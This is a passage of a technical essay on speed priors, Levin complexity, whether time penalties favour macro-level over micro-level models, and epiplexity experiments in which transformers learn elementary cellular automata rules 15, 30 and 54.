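
Filan and colleagues suspected that their result does not hold for Schmidhuber's prior when the sequence is random, but they left the question open. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), from later the same year, reported that no such guarantees were known. Nobody appears to have settled the question since. The question matters less if, as Schmidhuber assumed, apparent noise comes from a deterministic program. If that program runs in polynomial time, the guarantee for sequences without randomness applies.

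### The cost of computing the priors

Both priors are computable, unlike the Solomonoff prior, but neither is practical. Filan and colleagues approximate them by running the phases of universal search and adding up the weights of the programs that print x. The table shows how long their methods take for a string of n bits.

| | Schmidhuber's prior | The 2016 variant |
|---|---|---|
| Any string | Exponential | Doubly exponential |
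| The start of a sequence that some program prints in polynomial time | Polynomial | Exponential |

The variant takes longer because it gives more weight to long programs. Under Schmidhuber's prior, the programs still unfinished after k phases have a total weight of at most 2^−k. The probability of x is never much less than 2^−2n, so a little over 2n phases are enough. Under the variant, long programs that finish quickly could still have a total weight of about 2/k after k phases. The probability of x may be only about 2^−n, so the search may need around 2^n phases. For a 20-bit string, this means roughly 40 phases for Schmidhuber's prior and a million for the variant, the last of which would take about 2^1,000,000 steps.

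Even the polynomial time in the table has a huge constant factor. The number of steps is proportional to 2^(2|p|), where |p| is the length in bits of the program that prints the sequence, so for a 100-bit program the constant includes a factor of 2^200.

No algorithm could compute either prior in polynomial time for every string. If one did, we could use it to build a sequence in which each bit is the one less likely under the prior. The sequence would be computable in polynomial time, so the prior should make only about log n errors on it, but by construction the prior would get every bit wrong. The same argument shows that any predictor that succeeds on everything computable in polynomial time must itself take longer than polynomial time.

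Recent methods still face these computational limits. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes an approximation that competes with every short, fast predictor, but its overhead grows exponentially with that predictor's length. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) describes a method that learns by drawing approximate samples from a time-bounded version of Solomonoff's distribution, so it doesn't have to compute the probability of any string. Roughly speaking, those probabilities can be computed efficiently only if one-way functions don't exist.

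### Tables, loops and colliding spheres

In some early experiments, a search much like the coin-tossing procedure above found programs that generalised well. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* describes a system that searched for programs to set the weights of a small neural network. On several toy problems, the system had only a few training examples, but the resulting network did extremely well on a much larger set of new examples.

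Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, is more pessimistic. He argues in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that speed priors often generalise badly even on very simple problems. For example, a strong enough speed penalty selects a lookup table, which contains nothing useful about inputs outside the training data.

He also expects speed priors to unroll loops. A program that adds two numbers can repeat the same instructions for each digit until it runs out of digits. If no number in the training data has more than ten digits, a program with ten copies of the instructions is faster because it never checks whether to continue, but it gives the wrong answer for eleven-digit numbers.

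Whether a prior favours such shortcuts depends on how heavily it penalises time. Suppose the instructions for one digit take 50 bits and each check takes two steps. Ten copies add 450 bits and save 20 steps. If the original program took 40 steps, unrolling halves the running time, which adds only one bit of advantage under the variant. A prior would favour the unrolled program only if it penalised each step by more than about 22 bits. A lookup table with a million random-looking answers is about a million bits long, so the variant favours any short rule that produces the same answers in fewer than about 2^1,000,000 steps.

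Hubinger's main example is a set of perfect spheres bouncing in a fixed cube. During training, most spheres collide only with their near neighbours. A simplicity prior should favour a program with one rule for collisions between any two spheres, because a list of exceptions would make the program longer. A speed prior strongly favours a program that checks only neighbouring pairs. This saves a lot of computing time in training, but the predictions fail completely once the spheres begin to mix.

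With 1,000 spheres, a program that checks every pair makes 499,500 checks per tick. If each sphere has six neighbours, a program that checks only neighbouring pairs makes 3,000. Being about 166 times as fast is worth seven or eight bits under the variant and about four under Schmidhuber's prior. But the faster program needs a list of neighbours, which would take tens of thousands of bits, so both priors should favour the program that checks every pair. A penalty of one bit per step strongly favours the neighbours-only program, because it saves almost 500,000 bits at every tick.

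Hubinger first replies, in defence of speed priors, that training data could be more varied. If the spheres often mix during training, the neighbours-only program misses collisions, and the corrections lengthen the description of the data. If each correction takes 30 bits, a single missed collision would outweigh the program's speed advantage under the variant. With a penalty of one bit per step, it would take more than 16,000 missed collisions per tick, far more than 1,000 spheres are likely to have. Varied data therefore help much more when the speed penalty is mild.

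A prior that heavily penalises slow programs can still predict well if there is a fast program that generalises. One such program divides the cube into boxes, sorts the spheres into them at every tick, and checks for collisions only within a box or between adjacent boxes. It is longer than the program that checks every pair, but much faster, and it still works when the spheres mix. A sphere's box number is a coarse-grained version of its position, and the program uses this number only to save time.

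Hubinger also suggests a reasonable mixture of speed and simplicity. He points out that an exact Kolmogorov-style prior is impossible to use in practice, so the mixture should be compared with other practical methods. The loss bound supports this reply, since the variant is one such mixture and makes few errors on any sequence with an efficient rule. But the bound limits only the number of errors, not when they occur, so a predictor could do well for a billion ticks and then make most of its errors just as the spheres start to mix.

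Hubinger also raises objections from outside toy problems. One is quantum physics, whose laws are short to state but slow to simulate. Another is double descent, in which a neural network's error on new data falls as the network grows, rises to a peak near the size at which it can just fit the training data, and then falls again. If smaller networks count as faster, the fastest network that fits the data is close to this peak.

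He replies that the number of layers may be a better measure of speed than total size, and that networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well. One reader adds that double-descent experiments vary the width of the layers, which hardly affects a network's speed. The experiments are therefore weak evidence against a penalty on depth, though they still give reason for caution about penalties on total computation.

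A penalty on slow programs might also fail to make a model favour fast programs in its own searches. Hubinger notes that a fast model may solve problems by searching for algorithms, and that the quickest search tends to find algorithms that are simple to specify. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* treats this as the central problem with speed priors. The model might then use the same kind of short, slow programs that the penalty was supposed to exclude. Hubinger responds that simplicity priors have a similar weakness, since the simplest search procedure need not use the same measure of simplicity as the prior that selected it.

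The strength of the lookup-table objection depends on the machine, because giant tables become slow once wire length counts towards computing time. One reader of Hubinger's essay sketches a version of this idea in which gates and wires take up space and cannot overlap, and the circuit that answers soonest is the most probable.

That prior would also affect the internal structure of models. A prior based on circuit size prefers one tangled circuit of 999 gates to two separate 500-gate circuits. Once wires take time and space, the two smaller circuits may be faster because their connections are shorter. The reader expects such a prior to be better at breaking problems into parts, but calls this an untested intuition.

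## How strong must the time penalty be before a macro-level model wins?

A micro-level model and a macro-level model of the same data can differ in length, accuracy and running time. Converting all of these into bits gives each model a single total:

total cost = L + E + f(t).

L is the length of the program, E is the number of bits it leaves unpredicted, and f(t) is the charge for running for t steps. The macro-level model has the lower total if

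f(t_micro) − f(t_macro) > (L_macro − L_micro) + (E_macro − E_micro).

In other words, it has to save more on time than it adds in code and errors.

Suppose a micro-level model of a film takes 2,000 bits of code, runs for 2^60 steps (about 10^18) and predicts the film perfectly. A macro-level model takes 50,000 bits, because it has to describe many kinds of object. It runs for only 2^30 steps (about a billion) but leaves 10,000 bits of the film unpredicted. The right-hand side of the inequality is then 48,000 extra bits of code plus 10,000 unpredicted bits, or 58,000 bits.

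Levin complexity adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the program's length. This time penalty is 30 bits for the macro-level model and 60 bits for the micro-level model, but the micro-level model still wins easily, with a total of 2,060 bits against 60,030. No speed-up could reverse this result, because even a macro-level model that ran in a single step would save only 60 bits. For the macro-level model to win, the penalty for each doubling of the running time would have to rise from one bit to more than 1,933.

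Any time budget from 2^30 steps up to just below 2^60 excludes the simulation, so the macro-level model wins. With a fixed penalty per step instead, the macro-level model wins if the penalty is above about 5 × 10^−14 bits, or one bit for every 20 trillion steps.

| Charge for time | Micro-level total (bits) | Macro-level total (bits) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 60,000 | Micro |
| Logarithm of running time | 2,060 | 60,030 | Micro |
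| Budget of 2^40 steps | excluded | 60,000 | Macro |
| 10^−14 bits per step | about 13,500 | 60,000 | Micro |
| 10^−13 bits per step | about 117,000 | 60,000 | Macro |

The penalty per step also has an upper limit, above which a program that just prints the film beats both models. If the film is a million bits long and printing it takes a million steps, the macro-level model loses to this program once the penalty exceeds about one bit per 1,100 steps. In this example, the highest penalty that favours the macro-level model is more than ten billion times the lowest. This range would make the tuning problem from earlier sections less serious, though a slower macro-level model would narrow the range.

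A longer film strengthens the case for exact simulation under a logarithmic time penalty, but weakens it under a penalty per step. Suppose the film is 1,000 times as long, and each new stretch takes as many steps as the first and leaves the macro-level model with another 10,000 unpredicted bits. The errors then come to ten million bits, but the saving under Levin complexity is still 30 bits, because both running times have grown by the same factor. Under a penalty per step, the saving on time grows as fast as the errors, while the extra code counts only once, so the penalty at which the macro-level model wins falls to about 9 × 10^−15 bits per step.

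### Simulating the whole universe

A simulation of 2^60 steps is small compared with a simulation of the universe. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimated in 2002 that the universe can have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations since it began. He started from a theorem that a system's energy limits how fast it can change from one distinguishable state to another. He then multiplied this maximum rate, for all the matter within the distance light can have travelled, by the age of the universe. The result simplifies to roughly

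(t / t_P)²,

where t is the age of the universe and t_P is the Planck time, about 5.4 × 10^−44 seconds.

This formula gives about 7 × 10^121 for an age of 14 billion years. A version that uses the density of matter and Lloyd's rounder figure of 10 billion years gives about 2 × 10^119. The difference hardly matters here, because their base-2 logarithms are about 405 and 397.

Under Levin complexity, simulating every operation in the history of the universe adds only about 400 bits, or 50 characters of ordinary program text. Even a macro-level model that took no time could save no more than that, so to win it would have to encode its additional concepts, and the corrections for its additional errors, in fewer than 50 characters. Schmidhuber's original speed prior counts length twice, which reduces the limit to 25 characters. Levin's penalty alone therefore gives little reason to abandon exact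 simulation.

Other ways of charging for time give a very different answer. Lloyd estimated, erring on the high side, that all the computers ever built had performed about 10^31 operations. A budget of that size is 89 orders of magnitude too small for the simulation. If each step is charged separately, a charge of about 6 × 10^−116 bits per step would cancel the 58,000-bit disadvantage in the example.

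### The starting state and the observer's location

A program that simulates the universe must specify the initial conditions as well as the laws, and it must find the observer's data in the output. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, shows why the last step can't be left out. A very short program can write the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on in one endless string, which contains every possible finite film. But specifying where a particular film appears takes about as many bits as the film itself. Hutter therefore prefers the theory with the smallest total length, counting the initial conditions, the laws and the observer's location.

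He guesses that a program for the Standard Model of particle physics plus gravity would take about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes (160,000 bits), though he suspects the shortest version is much shorter, perhaps a tenth of this. Locating the observer adds only about 111 bits: 75 to pick out the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed, three to pick out Earth from the eight planets, and 33 to pick out one person from seven billion.

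This method needs code to recognise stars, planets and people in the simulation's output, which would contain high-level concepts. Hutter mentions the alternative of giving the observer's coordinates in space and time. The universe is about 8 × 10^60 Planck times old, so specifying a moment to the nearest Planck time takes 203 bits. Each coordinate in space takes about as many, if light travels one unit of distance per Planck time. The full address is about 810 bits long and requires no concept of a star or a person.

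The program also has to convert the physical state at that address into a film, for instance by reading the electric charges in a camera's memory chip. The length of this conversion code is hard to estimate, but it has to describe only one device. This code might be the only part of a simulation-based model of the film that contains something like a macro-level variable.

The starting state could need a much longer description, as a random board in the Game of Life does. Tegmark (1996), in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, argues that quantum mechanics may avoid this problem. On his account, the early universe was in a simple, symmetrical quantum state. Gravity and other chaotic processes then amplified microscopic fluctuations into a superposition, or combination, of very different histories. Earth forms in one place in one history and a metre further north in another.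 *Law without law* (2017) notes that a very short program could then produce the universe's present quantum state from only the initial state, the laws and the time since the Big Bang, although running it would take an immense amount of computation.

All these histories together take few bits to describe, but picking out the one an observer sees takes many. Suppose an experimenter measures the spins of 1,000 silver atoms, each equally likely to be up or down, and writes the results in a notebook. The description of the whole quantum state hardly grows, because it includes every possible set of results. A program that outputs her particular notebook needs 1,000 extra bits. Tegmark assumes that all the outcomes happen, in different branches of the superposition. If instead only one outcome happens, at random, the universe as a whole gets more complicated with each measurement, but the notebook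 still takes 1,000 bits.

These extra bits don't favour the macro-level model, which can't predict the spins either. As Hutter points out, data that no theory under comparison predicts add the same amount to every total and can be ignored. *Is the Universe Really So Simple?* objects to Tegmark by asking whether physics is concerned with the information in the whole superposition or with the apparent information within one branch. Hutter's point answers most of this objection too, because the apparent information is what matters for a model of a film, and both kinds of model have to include it.

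### Quantum simulation on an ordinary computer

The 400-bit figure assumes a quantum computer. Lloyd presents 10^120 as a lower bound on the operations such a machine would need to simulate the universe. On a classical computer, which does not exploit quantum effects, the known exact methods take exponential time.

The state of N quantum bits, or qubits, is in general a list of 2^N numbers, so each additional qubit doubles the list. According to *Large-Scale Quantum Circuit Simulation on an Exascale System for QPU Benchmarking* (2026), one processor of the European supercomputer JUPITER can hold the state of 34 qubits, but 48 qubits need 16,384 processors. De Raedt, Kraus and colleagues simulated 50 qubits on the same number of processors by storing each number in two bytes instead of 16 (*Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer*, 2025).

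Simulating one operation on the qubits takes a number of steps roughly proportional to 2^N. For G operations, the charge under Levin complexity is therefore about

N + log₂ G bits.

A circuit that adds numbers using 50 qubits has 1,001 operations, so simulating it adds about 60 bits to the time penalty. Each further qubit adds one more bit. At around 58,000 qubits, the penalty would cancel the macro-level model's disadvantage in the example. Lloyd estimates that the matter in the universe can store about 10^90 bits. If an exact simulation has to track that many qubits, the penalty rises from 400 bits to about 10^90, and almost any macro-level model would beat the exact simulation.

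Even small amounts of ordinary matter cause this problem. Laughlin and Pines, in *The Theory of Everything*, note that if the quantum state of one particle takes N numbers to describe, k particles take N^k. On a grid of 100 points in each direction, one particle takes a million numbers and ten particles take 10^60. Each particle then adds about 20 bits to the Levin complexity. Laughlin and Pines put the practical limit for accurate solutions at about ten particles and say that no computer will ever get past it. Lloyd's argument suggests that a quantum computer could. For ordinary computers, the limit has hardly moved. In 2025, *Multiconfigurational Study on the Contribution of the Nondynamical and Dynamical Correlation Energies* still described direct solutions as realistic only for the lightest atoms and a few two-atom molecules.

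The result under Levin complexity therefore depends heavily on the type of computer used to define it. Ordinary computers can simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown. Squaring the running time, for example, would raise a time penalty of 400 bits only to 800. Nobody knows how to simulate every quantum computer on an ordinary one with only a polynomial slowdown. Such a method would also let ordinary computers factor large numbers quickly, because quantum computers can do so with Shor's algorithm.

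This seems to be the best argument that a logarithmic penalty could be enough to rule out exact simulation. But the winning model might still describe qubits, electrons or atoms, rather than objects and agents, if it uses a shortcut. De Raedt and colleagues describe several shortcuts for special cases. Tensor networks represent a quantum state compactly if its parts are only weakly entangled, meaning that their states are close to independent. Another method cuts a circuit into smaller pieces, which works if few operations connect them.

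Suppose an approximate simulation follows every atom, takes 10^100 steps and predicts the film almost as well as exact quantum mechanics would. Under a logarithmic time penalty, those steps add only 332 bits, so a macro-level model that has to beat this simulation again has very little room for extra code. Because exact quantum mechanics is so hard to compute, the penalty may favour approximate models over it without favouring models much coarser than atoms.

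### Believing a theory and running it

Physicists believe theories even when they can't carry out the calculations. *From digital hype to analogue reality* cites Paul Dirac's remark, from around 1929, that the laws behind all of chemistry were completely known but led to equations far too complicated to solve. Laughlin and Pines explain that physicists trust these equations because solutions for isolated atoms and small molecules agree with experiment in minute detail. Physicists assume that the same equations govern a cup of tea because a separate law for large collections of atoms would make the theory longer.

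That reasoning doesn't involve computing time, and on one view a prior over physical laws shouldn't either. Hutter accepts that a theory is less useful if it is hard to compute with, but thinks this has no bearing on whether it is the right theory. His example is quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrically charged particles, which he calls "computationally a nightmare". Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* makes a similar point against speed priors. The central equation of the Standard Model fits on a page but is very slow to simulate. Physicists know many approximations that give nearly the same results much faster, but they see no evidence that nature works by any of them.

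Schmidhuber takes the opposite view, because he assumes that the universe is the output of a computer with limited time. He uses his speed prior to predict that the chance of the universe lasting 2^n times as long as it already has is at most 2^−n. He also predicts that events that look random, such as neutron decay, come from a fast pseudorandom generator that physicists could discover, and that large-scale quantum computing won't work well because it would require exponentially growing resources.

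The last prediction is a good test because a quantum computer can be built to run calculations for which the known shortcuts fail. A machine with 1,000 reliable qubits might do a calculation that would take an ordinary computer about 2^1,000 steps. A speed prior defined on an ordinary computer would then penalize the hypothesis that the machine works by about 1,000 bits more than an equally short hypothesis that it quickly fails. In late 2025, De Raedt and colleagues wrote that processors with more than 50 qubits existed but were still too noisy for long calculations. They also pointed to experiments in which stronger error correction made the stored information last exponentially longer. Those experiments are some evidence against Schmidhuber's prediction, but the large-scale machine that would settle it has not yet been built.

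Leaving computing time out of a prior over physical laws seems easier to justify to the extent that doing so requires no assumption about what runs the universe. But a reasoner with limited computing power still has to consider time when choosing which model to run, because a program that never finishes produces no predictions, however accurate its laws are. Such a reasoner can therefore give most of its credence to exact quantum mechanics and still forecast tomorrow's traffic with a model of cars and drivers, and its forecasts will use that model's concepts.

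Hubinger gives a separate reason to use a speed prior for high-level phenomena. Computation takes energy, so processes selected for using little energy are likely to be fast. He suggests that the human brain is one such process, so a prior that favours fast programs might model people well. On this argument, a time penalty can improve predictions even for a reasoner with unlimited time, because the process it is predicting had little time to compute.

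### Can high-level concepts shorten a description without a time limit?

All the calculations so far assume that high-level concepts make a program longer. *Research Agenda* claims that they make it shorter. Its example is the Pile, a large collection of text used to train language models. It argues that a good enough program for compressing the Pile would exploit abstract patterns in the text, and so would have to discover them.

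The R pentomino is a counterexample, because the rule of the Game of Life and five starting cells generate its whole history. A defender of the claim could reply that our universe is noisier, because random events and unknown details of the starting state keep adding information. Living cells, people and firms persist despite this noise, so naming them might avoid repeated descriptions of their parts.

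The reply conflicts with a basic limit on codes. Suppose the exact laws, together with a distribution over starting states, give each possible film x a probability P(x), and the real film is a sample from this distribution. Hutter notes that a code of −log₂ P(x) bits is then the shortest possible with high probability. For any particular alternative code, the chance of saving k bits or more is at most 2^−k, so a code based on cells and people has less than one chance in a million of saving 20 bits or more.

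This is because P already reflects every structure the laws produce. If cells usually survive the noise, films in which they survive have higher probabilities and shorter codes, even though the program for P has no variable for a cell. Unknown details of the starting state make no difference, because the program can go through the possible starting states in a fixed order and stop at one that leads to the film. Specifying which one takes about −log₂ P(x) bits, and details that never affect the film add no bits.

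This argument covers only the unpredicted bits. The micro-level model also needs bits to specify the laws and locate the observer's data, between 17,000 and 161,000 on Hutter's estimates, plus the code for reading the camera. A macro-level model can therefore win without any time penalty if the data are too narrow for the micro-level model to save that many bits elsewhere.

The astronomical tables from 1600 that Hutter uses to compare models of the solar system are a good example. A model that treats the Sun and the six planets then known as single points needs a position, a velocity and a mass for each, which makes 49 numbers, or about 2,000 bits at 40 bits each. Newton's law of gravity and the conversion to a view from Earth might take a few thousand more. The total is well below 17,000 bits, and the exact simulation would still need extra bits to pick out a history with these particular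 orbits. For these tables, a preference for short programs is enough to favour the planet-level model, even without a time penalty.

The Pile is much broader, so a macro-level model of it has to state many separate facts about materials, weather, bodies and diseases, which an exact simulation would derive from the laws. Laughlin and Pines deny that all such regularities can be deduced from the microscopic equations, but their argument relies on the need for approximations, and a computer with unlimited time would not need them. Accidents of history, such as the spelling of a word, take bits in either model, but in the simulation they take them only once, because the simulated people copy the spelling from one another. By not stating the laws, the macro-level model saves at most about 20 kilobytes plus the code for reading the data, and the facts it has to state would probably take far more.

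High-level concepts can also shorten a description if they appear in the starting state itself. Suppose a board of a million cells starts with 100 gliders and is otherwise empty. Listing the 500 filled cells takes about 6,200 bits. Specifying each glider takes 20 bits for its position and four for its heading and stage in the cycle, so all 100 take 2,400 bits, plus a short definition of a glider. Using the concept therefore saves thousands of bits, even with no limit on computing time. If Tegmark is right about the early universe, though, its initial state was nearly uniform and contained nothing like these gliders. Stars, living cells and people formed later under the laws of physics.

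## What does a learner with limited computing time extract from simple rules?

When a time budget rules out exact simulation, the best remaining model may be longer, less accurate or both. In January 2026, Finzi and colleagues proposed measuring these two effects separately. Epiplexity is the length of the best model that runs within the budget, and time-bounded entropy is the number of bits this model leaves unpredicted.

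The definition applies to a source of data, X, such as a camera that could record many different films. A program P counts as a model of the source if, within T steps, it can both produce a random sample and compute the probability P(x) of any given string x. The best model, P*, is the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where E is the average over the data the source might produce. If two programs tie, the shorter one wins. Epiplexity, S, and time-bounded entropy, H, are the two parts of this minimum:

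S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

The previous section compared a micro-level and a macro-level model of a million-bit film. Suppose the models' lengths and errors are averages over many films of the same kind. A third model treats every bit as a coin toss and uses about 100 bits of code and 2^20 steps. If no other programs do better, the results are as follows.

| Time budget | Best model | Epiplexity (bits) | Time-bounded entropy (bits) |
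|---|---|---|---|
| 2^25 steps | Coin tosses | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 2^40 steps | Macro-level | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| 2^65 steps | Micro-level | 2,000 | 0 |

Raising the time limit can never increase the total, because every program that met the old limit still meets the new one. Epiplexity, however, can rise or fall. In this example, it rises when the learner first has enough time to use a catalogue of objects, and falls when exact simulation makes the catalogue unnecessary.

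### Random-looking data

Some simple rules give a time-limited learner almost nothing to learn. For example, no efficient test can reliably distinguish the outputs of a pseudorandom generator from coin tosses. Suppose a generator with 5,000 bits of code turns a 256-bit random seed into a million bits of output in 2^30 steps. Each output then has a Levin complexity of at most 5,286 bits. Yet Finzi and colleagues proved that, for any polynomial time budget, the time-bounded entropy of such a source is almost as high as that of real coin tosses, and its epiplexity is close to the length of the coin-toss model.

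The measures differ because Levin complexity is defined for one string, so the program can contain the seed, whereas epiplexity is defined for the source, which uses a new seed each time. A short program can sample from the source quickly by tossing coins for the seed and running the generator. But epiplexity requires a model that can also compute the probability of any given string, which means working out how many seeds produce it. Trying all 2^256 seeds would take far too long.

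The proof turns any successful model into a test that breaks the generator. Suppose a model saves at least 20 bits on some n-bit string, by giving it a probability of at least 2^−(n−20). Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2^(n−20) strings can have one that high, which is fewer than one in a million of all n-bit strings. If the generator's outputs were in this group much more often, anyone could distinguish them from coin tosses by running the model and checking the probability. The same argument works for every number of bits saved. Adding up the cases gives

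H(X) ≥ n − 2 − nε,

where ε is the largest advantage over chance that any efficient test can have. The coin-toss model already achieves a total of n bits plus a constant. The best model therefore has room for only a constant plus about nε bits of its own, and ε shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the seed gets longer.

This theorem assumes that secure pseudorandom generators exist, which is true if and only if one-way functions exist. The assumption is slightly stronger than the usual one because the generator has to withstand tests with a long list of helpful facts built in. A model may be almost as long as the data, so it could contain such a list.

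*The program is still there* (2026) proves that if one-way functions exist, some sources produce N-bit strings that all have fast programs of about √N bits, but for which no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding even a fast program of N/2 bits. For million-bit strings, this would mean that programs of about 1,000 bits exist, but an efficient search can't reliably find even one of 500,000 bits. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) similarly interprets Liu and Pass's theorem as a limit on recovering a string's short description from the string alone.

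Finzi and colleagues also explain why they didn't define epiplexity for single strings. An older measure for single strings, sophistication, has no time limit and is roughly the length of the model in a near-shortest two-part code for the string. If one simply adds a time limit, a short interpreter with a timer can serve as the model for every string, because it runs whatever program the second part of the code contains. The second part then holds all the structure, so the model's length no longer measures it. Epiplexity avoids this problem because an interpreter can't quickly compute the total probability of all the programs that print a given string.

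So far, the theory guarantees only a little epiplexity. Again assuming that one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues proved that the epiplexity of some sources grows at least as fast as the logarithm of n. They note that this is very modest compared with the growth they estimate for natural data.

### A definition of emergence

People often call a pattern emergent if it follows from simple rules but is hard to foresee from them. Finzi and colleagues make this precise by comparing two observers with different limits on computing time. Both see a system's starting state X and have to predict a later state. Φ(X) is the state after one tick, and Φ^k(X) the state after k ticks.

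The system is epiplexity-emergent if two conditions hold as its size, n, grows. For one tick, the difference between the lengths of the observers' best models,

S_poor(Φ(X) | X) − S_rich(Φ(X) | X),

stays within constant limits. For k ticks, the difference

S_poor(Φ^k(X) | X) − S_rich(Φ^k(X) | X)

grows without limit. The number of ticks, k, may depend on n, and the poorer observer's budget must become a vanishing fraction of the richer one's.

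In the Game of Life, one tick on a board of 1,000 by 1,000 cells takes a million updates. An observer limited to ten million steps and one limited to a billion can both apply the rule directly, so their models can be equally short. Predicting 400 ticks takes 400 million updates, so only the second observer can still apply the rule directly. The first needs a catalogue of gliders, blocks and other shapes. Larger boards contain more kinds of shape, so Finzi and colleagues expect the first observer's best model to keep growing with the board.

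They haven't proved that the Game of Life meets the definition, and they think a proof would be difficult because small changes to the rule can destroy the emergent behaviour. The definition is also broader than the example suggests. It requires growth in the model of the observer with less computing time, but that growth could be a table of special cases that nobody would recognise as objects.

### Three rules and a row of 64 cells

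To test these ideas, Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata, one-dimensional relatives of the Game of Life. Each cell in a row is filled or empty, and its next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a next state to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules.

The three rules chosen were 15, 30 and 54. Under rule 15, each cell becomes the opposite of its left neighbour. Under rule 30, a cell copies its left neighbour if the cell itself and its right neighbour are both empty, and otherwise becomes the opposite of its left neighbour. Under rule 54, a cell changes if at least one neighbour is filled, and otherwise stays the same.

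Each example started with a random row of 64 cells. The rule ran for 1,000 ticks to remove short-lived patterns, and the resulting row was the input, X. The target, Y, was the row 48 ticks later. The learners were transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and had one to nine layers. They had to predict Y directly from X.

Measuring epiplexity requires estimating how many bits it takes to describe a trained network. Storing every weight can take far more bits than necessary, so the researchers describe the training process instead. A quick estimate is the area between the network's loss curve during training and its final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 1 bit per cell to 0.5 bits over ten million cells, the area is 2.5 million bits. The area is close to zero if the network learns nothing or learns everything almost at once.

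The automata experiments used a stricter method with two networks. The first learns from the real data, and the second learns from samples that the first generates. Rebuilding the second network takes only enough bits to specify those samples, which is few if the two networks' predictions are already similar. The quick estimate is usually several times higher than the stricter one, but both methods tend to rank datasets similarly. In both methods, the time budget covers training as well as prediction, because rebuilding the model means repeating its training.

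| Rule | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Quickly reaches the optimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Doesn't improve | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

Rule 15 is easy because each tick moves the pattern one cell to the right and reverses every cell's value. After 48 ticks the reversals cancel out, so the whole pattern has only moved 48 cells to the right, if the ends of the row are joined. Rule 30's output looks random to these networks, like the pseudorandom generator's. The networks had a lot to learn only from rule 54, although all three rules are equally short and take the same number of updates to run.

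However, the networks were not short of total computation. Simulating 48 ticks on a row of 64 cells takes 3,072 updates, while even the smallest network, with one layer of width 16, does roughly 800,000 arithmetic operations per row. Exact simulation of the whole test set, which had 100 million cells in about 1.6 million rows, takes around five billion updates. If epiplexity is the minimum over all programs, as defined, its true value is small for all three rules, because a short program can simulate them well within the networks' budgets.

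The networks were probably limited by how many operations they could do one after another, which is closer to a limit on circuit depth than on circuit size. A network with nine layers has no obvious way to carry out 48 updates in sequence. In another of the paper's experiments, a transformer predicted rule 30 essentially perfectly over eight ticks.

The measurements therefore show what transformers extract through ordinary training. Finzi and colleagues restrict their estimates to neural networks because searching over all programs is infeasible, and they think the resulting errors are mostly too small to change the ranking of datasets. For rule 30, though, the difference between the best transformer and the best program makes up nearly all of the time-bounded entropy. The narrower result still helps predict what AI systems will learn, since they too are limited to models of the world that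 training can reach.

Slow learning could also inflate the estimates. If a network takes a long time to find a short rule, the area under its loss curve is large. A high estimate of epiplexity is therefore weaker evidence of a long catalogue than a high exact value would be.

### Direct prediction and prediction in stages

A second experiment used rule 54 again, this time for 64 ticks, and gave some networks a way to simulate the automaton. One group predicted the final row directly, as before. Another first wrote out intermediate rows and used them to predict later ones, much as a language model writes out its reasoning. The researchers tried 2, 4, 8 and 16 stages, with networks of up to 32 layers. They counted the intermediate rows towards both the running time and the length of the code.

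Only the 16-stage version ever beat direct prediction. It wrote out every fourth row, so each cell it predicted depended on only nine cells of the previous written row, which can form 512 patterns. With eight stages, each stage covered eight ticks, and a cell depended on 17 cells, which can form 131,072 patterns. Finzi and colleagues suggest that, with fewer stages, each prediction remained too hard to justify the extra work of writing out rows.

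With little computation, direct prediction gave the shorter total description. As computation increased, the direct networks predicted better and their epiplexity rose. Above a threshold, the 16-stage networks suddenly did better, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped sharply.

Finzi and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between storing shortcuts and simulating the rule. Below the threshold, the staged networks can't work through all the ticks, so they do best by predicting directly with an increasingly long list of shortcuts. Above it, a network can learn the short rule and apply it repeatedly. The list of shortcuts is then longer and less accurate than the rule, and its only advantage, speed, no longer matters.

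Finzi and colleagues measured the losses, code lengths and threshold, but they inferred what the shortcuts contain. They think the direct networks probably recognise gliders and learn how gliders collide. Rule 54 does have gliders, and the paper cites a 2006 catalogue of their collisions. But a network could also improve by learning the repeating background between gliders or by memorising common fragments of rows, and total code length can't distinguish these possibilities.

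A better test would be to check whether the network represents the gliders internally. If it uses them to make predictions, researchers should be able to read a glider's position from the network's internal activity. Changing that activity to move the glider should also change the predicted row in the matching place.

*How Local Rules Generate Emergent Structure in Cellular Automata* (Pita, 2026) reviews several methods for finding such objects in recorded runs of the automata. One identifies domains, regions with a regular pattern that persists from tick to tick. The boundaries between domains are particles, such as gliders, which move through the row and may destroy or create other particles when they meet. These definitions would let a researcher list the objects in each row before checking whether a network represents them.

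Researchers have found no domains for rule 30, so they can't define particles for it. This is consistent with the networks learning nothing from it. Rule 18 would be a harder test. Its runs look just as random, but they contain a domain in which every other cell is empty. The particles are the boundaries between shifted copies of this domain, and they wander at random. Finzi and colleagues estimated epiplexity for ten rules, but not for rule 18. If networks extracted a lot from rule 18 and nothing from rule 30, that would strengthen the case that epiplexity tracks domains and particles.

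Pita also predicts structure directly from the rule, by counting the local patterns in which neighbouring cells can update independently of each other. Across the 88 kinds of rule that remain after removing mirror images and similar duplicates, this count has a rank correlation of 0.89 with how common stable, independent regions are when the rule runs. Whether a rule produces lasting regions therefore depends heavily on the details of its table, which fits the very different results for rules 15, 30 and 54.

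### Concepts the generating program doesn't use

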